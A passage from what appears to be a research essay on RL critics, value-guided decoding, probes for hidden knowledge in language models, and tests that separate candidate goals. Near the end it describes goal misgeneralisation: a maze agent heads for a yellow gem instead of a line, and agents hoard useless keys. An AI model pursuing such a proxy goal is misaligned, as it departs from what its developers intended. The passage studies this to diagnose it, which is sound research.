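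Other work also links better critics to better training. In *Privy to the Foil* (2026), a PPO critic at the end of a solution scored the successful attempt higher in 78% of pairs, but it scored only 15% at picking the best of several states from the same problem, where 0% is chance. A critic with access to extra information reached about 94% and 50% on these measures. *EVPO* (2026) reports that the sign of the explained variance predicts whether a critic helps or harms training, which makes sense because a negative value means that the critic does worse than a constant. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), the benefit of an ordinary pretrained critic faded until the policy was barely better than those trained without one, while a more accurate generative critic produced a better policy.

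*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains such failures differently. Its critic's estimate didn't fall at the step containing an error, even when that error later led to a contradiction. The paper attributes this to the critic estimating the chance of final success rather than whether the current step is correct. That would be a good explanation if the model usually recovers from such errors. If an error ruins the solution, however, the true chance of success falls at that step, and the critic's estimate is inaccurate. Sampling continuations from just before and just after the error would show whether the chance of success falls.

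All these critics learned from outcome labels, often as separate networks, so their failures are weak evidence about what the policy represents. The policy's own probabilities might rank the five next steps better than the critic does, but Kazemnejad and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### Searching with a saved critic

A critic can also know something useful that the policy doesn't act on. Developers usually discard the critic after training, but Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept it and used it to choose words. One of their policies was a version of GPT-2 that PPO had trained to continue negative texts in a positive tone, with rewards from a separate sentiment classifier. To choose each token, they ran a tree search that repeats four steps 50 times:

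1. Starting from the current text, follow the branch with the highest Q(s, a) + c π(a|s) √N(s)/(1 + N(s′)) until reaching a text the search has not yet examined. N counts earlier visits, s′ is the text after adding token a, and c controls how much the search explores.
2. Add branches for the 50 next tokens that the policy considers most probable.
3. Score the new text with the critic.
4. Update the values and visit counts along the path.

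The search then favours the token with the most visits. These are the results for positive continuations, where lower perplexity means more fluent text:

| Method | Positive texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| Critic picks the best of 50 finished texts | 51.5% | 3.56 |
| Critic scores each next token, no search | 62.5% | 4.94 |
| Search with the critic | 86.7% | 3.42 |
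| Search with the reward classifier instead | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| Policy alone, 4 times more training | 75.5% | 3.87 |
| Policy alone, 9 times more training | 86.3% | 4.12 |

For negative continuations, search with the critic raised the success rate from 65.3% to 91.1%. An outside program can use the critic's estimates, but most of the benefit depends on looking ahead. In a test with a chatbot, choosing tokens by the critic's score without search cut the average reward from 1.72 to 0.89, while the full search raised it slightly, to 1.75. PPO doesn't train the critic to match the final reward once a text is complete, which helps explain why the critic fails to pick the best finished text.

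These results don't show that the original policy contained unused knowledge about sentiment. The critic was a separate model that learned from the classifier's scores, and searching with the classifier itself worked almost as well. With more training on the same rewards, the policy produced nearly as many positive texts without any search. PPO also penalised the policy for moving too far from the original GPT-2, so the policy was never trained for positive sentiment alone. Like the robot selector in the push-plate task, the search could also score what followed from each choice before making it, which the policy could not do.

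### Answers a model never gives

Studies of hidden knowledge come closer to showing that a policy ignores information it has. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three language models about 1,700 factual questions each, such as who wrote a book or which company makes a vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers per question and added the reference answer if it was missing. They defined a model's knowledge of a fact as

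K = the share of (correct, incorrect) answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher

and compared different ways of scoring the answers. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of producing the answer or of calling it correct when asked. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's features for the question and answer together. Hidden knowledge means that K is higher with the internal score than with any external one.

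The probe did better than the best external score for every model and type of question. K was 40% higher on average, 57% higher for Gemma and 14% higher for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one, even though the model hadn't produced the reference answer once in 1,000 attempts.

For example, when Gemma had to name the company that produces the Volvo B58 bus, it gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", but the probe ranked that answer first.

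The practical gain was smaller. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, while choosing the most probable answer raised it to 22.3%. If the samples had always included the reference answer, choosing with the probe would have given 32.0%.

The probe could not have learned these facts from its labels. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions and removed any that also appeared in the test. The probe did almost as well when trained on half as many. They mainly used questions the model could answer, so that the probe would learn to separate right answers from wrong ones instead of easy questions from hard ones.

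But the labels could have taught the value readout how right answers are worded. Every correct training answer matched the reference wording exactly, while the incorrect ones were sampled at a high temperature, which tends to produce odder text. The added reference answers also used the reference wording. Wording can't be the whole explanation, since many wrong answers, such as "BMW", are also well-formed names. Adding reference answers from other questions as decoys would show how much the wording matters.

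Another useful control would be a probe on a general text encoder. When Ashuach and colleagues predicted correctness from the question alone, a model's own features did only slightly better than an encoder's on factual questions. Gekhman and colleagues' probe also uses the answer, so it might have a larger advantage over an encoder probe, but they don't report this comparison.

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first probe chose the correct option more often than the model did, and the second was often more than 90% accurate. The first is an outcome readout and the second a preference readout, and both targets are decodable even though they diverge. They trained the first probe on labelled questions from each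 dataset, so part of its advantage may come from patterns in the dataset that the model never represented as evidence for an answer.

### A verdict behind a bad threshold

Sometimes the information has already reached the model's output. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A linear probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, even on logical structures the probe had not been trained on.

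The difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" did nearly as well as the probe, with an AUC of 0.89 and no training. The model favoured "yes" so strongly that even its lowest scores were above the threshold. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it almost as much. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher.

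The output scores use no labels, so most of what the probe found must have been in the model already. The model's probabilities depended on whether the conclusion was valid, although its top answer never did. The remaining gap of 0.08 for the small model could come from information that the output layer misses, or from something the probe learned from labels. The labels taught the probe little on a test that involved following four to six moves on a grid, where a probe with 1,600 labelled cases had an AUC of only 0.58.

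Villuri and colleagues use the comparison to separate three cases. If the output scores rank answers well, the threshold is wrong. If only the probe ranks them well, the output layer misses the information. If neither does, there is no sign that the model has the information. They suggest that most reported hidden knowledge may be a threshold problem, but this can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because a constant bias towards "yes" raises the score of every answer to a question and leaves their ranking unchanged.

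Their results cast more doubt on correctness probes when models had to write the conclusions themselves. With labels from keyword matching, ten visible features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness about as well as a probe (AUC 0.87 and 0.86). With more careful labels and a larger model, the visible features did clearly better than the probe (0.95 and 0.82). These models often failed by writing fragments, so the errors were easy to see.

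*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests what a model knows without using labels, by giving it the first token of the correct answer and checking whether it can finish the answer. As a control, it also tries the first tokens of wrong answers that are of the same type and were equally probable beforehand. If the correct first token helps more, a probe can't have supplied the missing knowledge, because the model completes the answer itself. This is a better test of what the policy knows than a readout, though a model that needs the first token may still be unable to use that knowledge in ordinary answers.

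The correctness probe in the Countdown experiment follows whichever answer the model is about to give. A probe like that would not reveal knowledge that the policy did not use.

### Agreement on familiar ground

Agreement on ordinary inputs is even less informative than disagreement. In the CoinRun training levels, a reward for reaching the coin, one for reaching the wall and one for moving right all favour the same route, so a readout of any of these would predict both success and the policy's actions well. Testing it on another 100,000 levels of the same kind would not help distinguish the three rewards.

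Suppose two candidate values each predict the policy's action with 95% probability in ordinary cases. However many of these cases we observe, they favour neither candidate. A single case where the observed action has a 95% probability under one candidate and 5% under the other favours the first by 19 to 1, and two independent cases of this kind favour it by 361 to 1.

Langosco and colleagues built such a case in a maze game. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, so it could have been following either the colour or the shape. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding runs where it got stuck or had to cross the red line to reach the gem. A readout that valued lines would therefore have matched the agent's behaviour in training but not in this test.

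In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was almost always worthwhile. When the team made keys plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, although half were useless. A readout that predicted reward from the number of keys might have looked very accurate before that change.

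Some candidates would still be impossible to separate, because policy invariance means that some different values predict the same actions in every situation. But a researcher can separate the coin, the wall and the direction by moving one object, provided they have thought of the alternatives.
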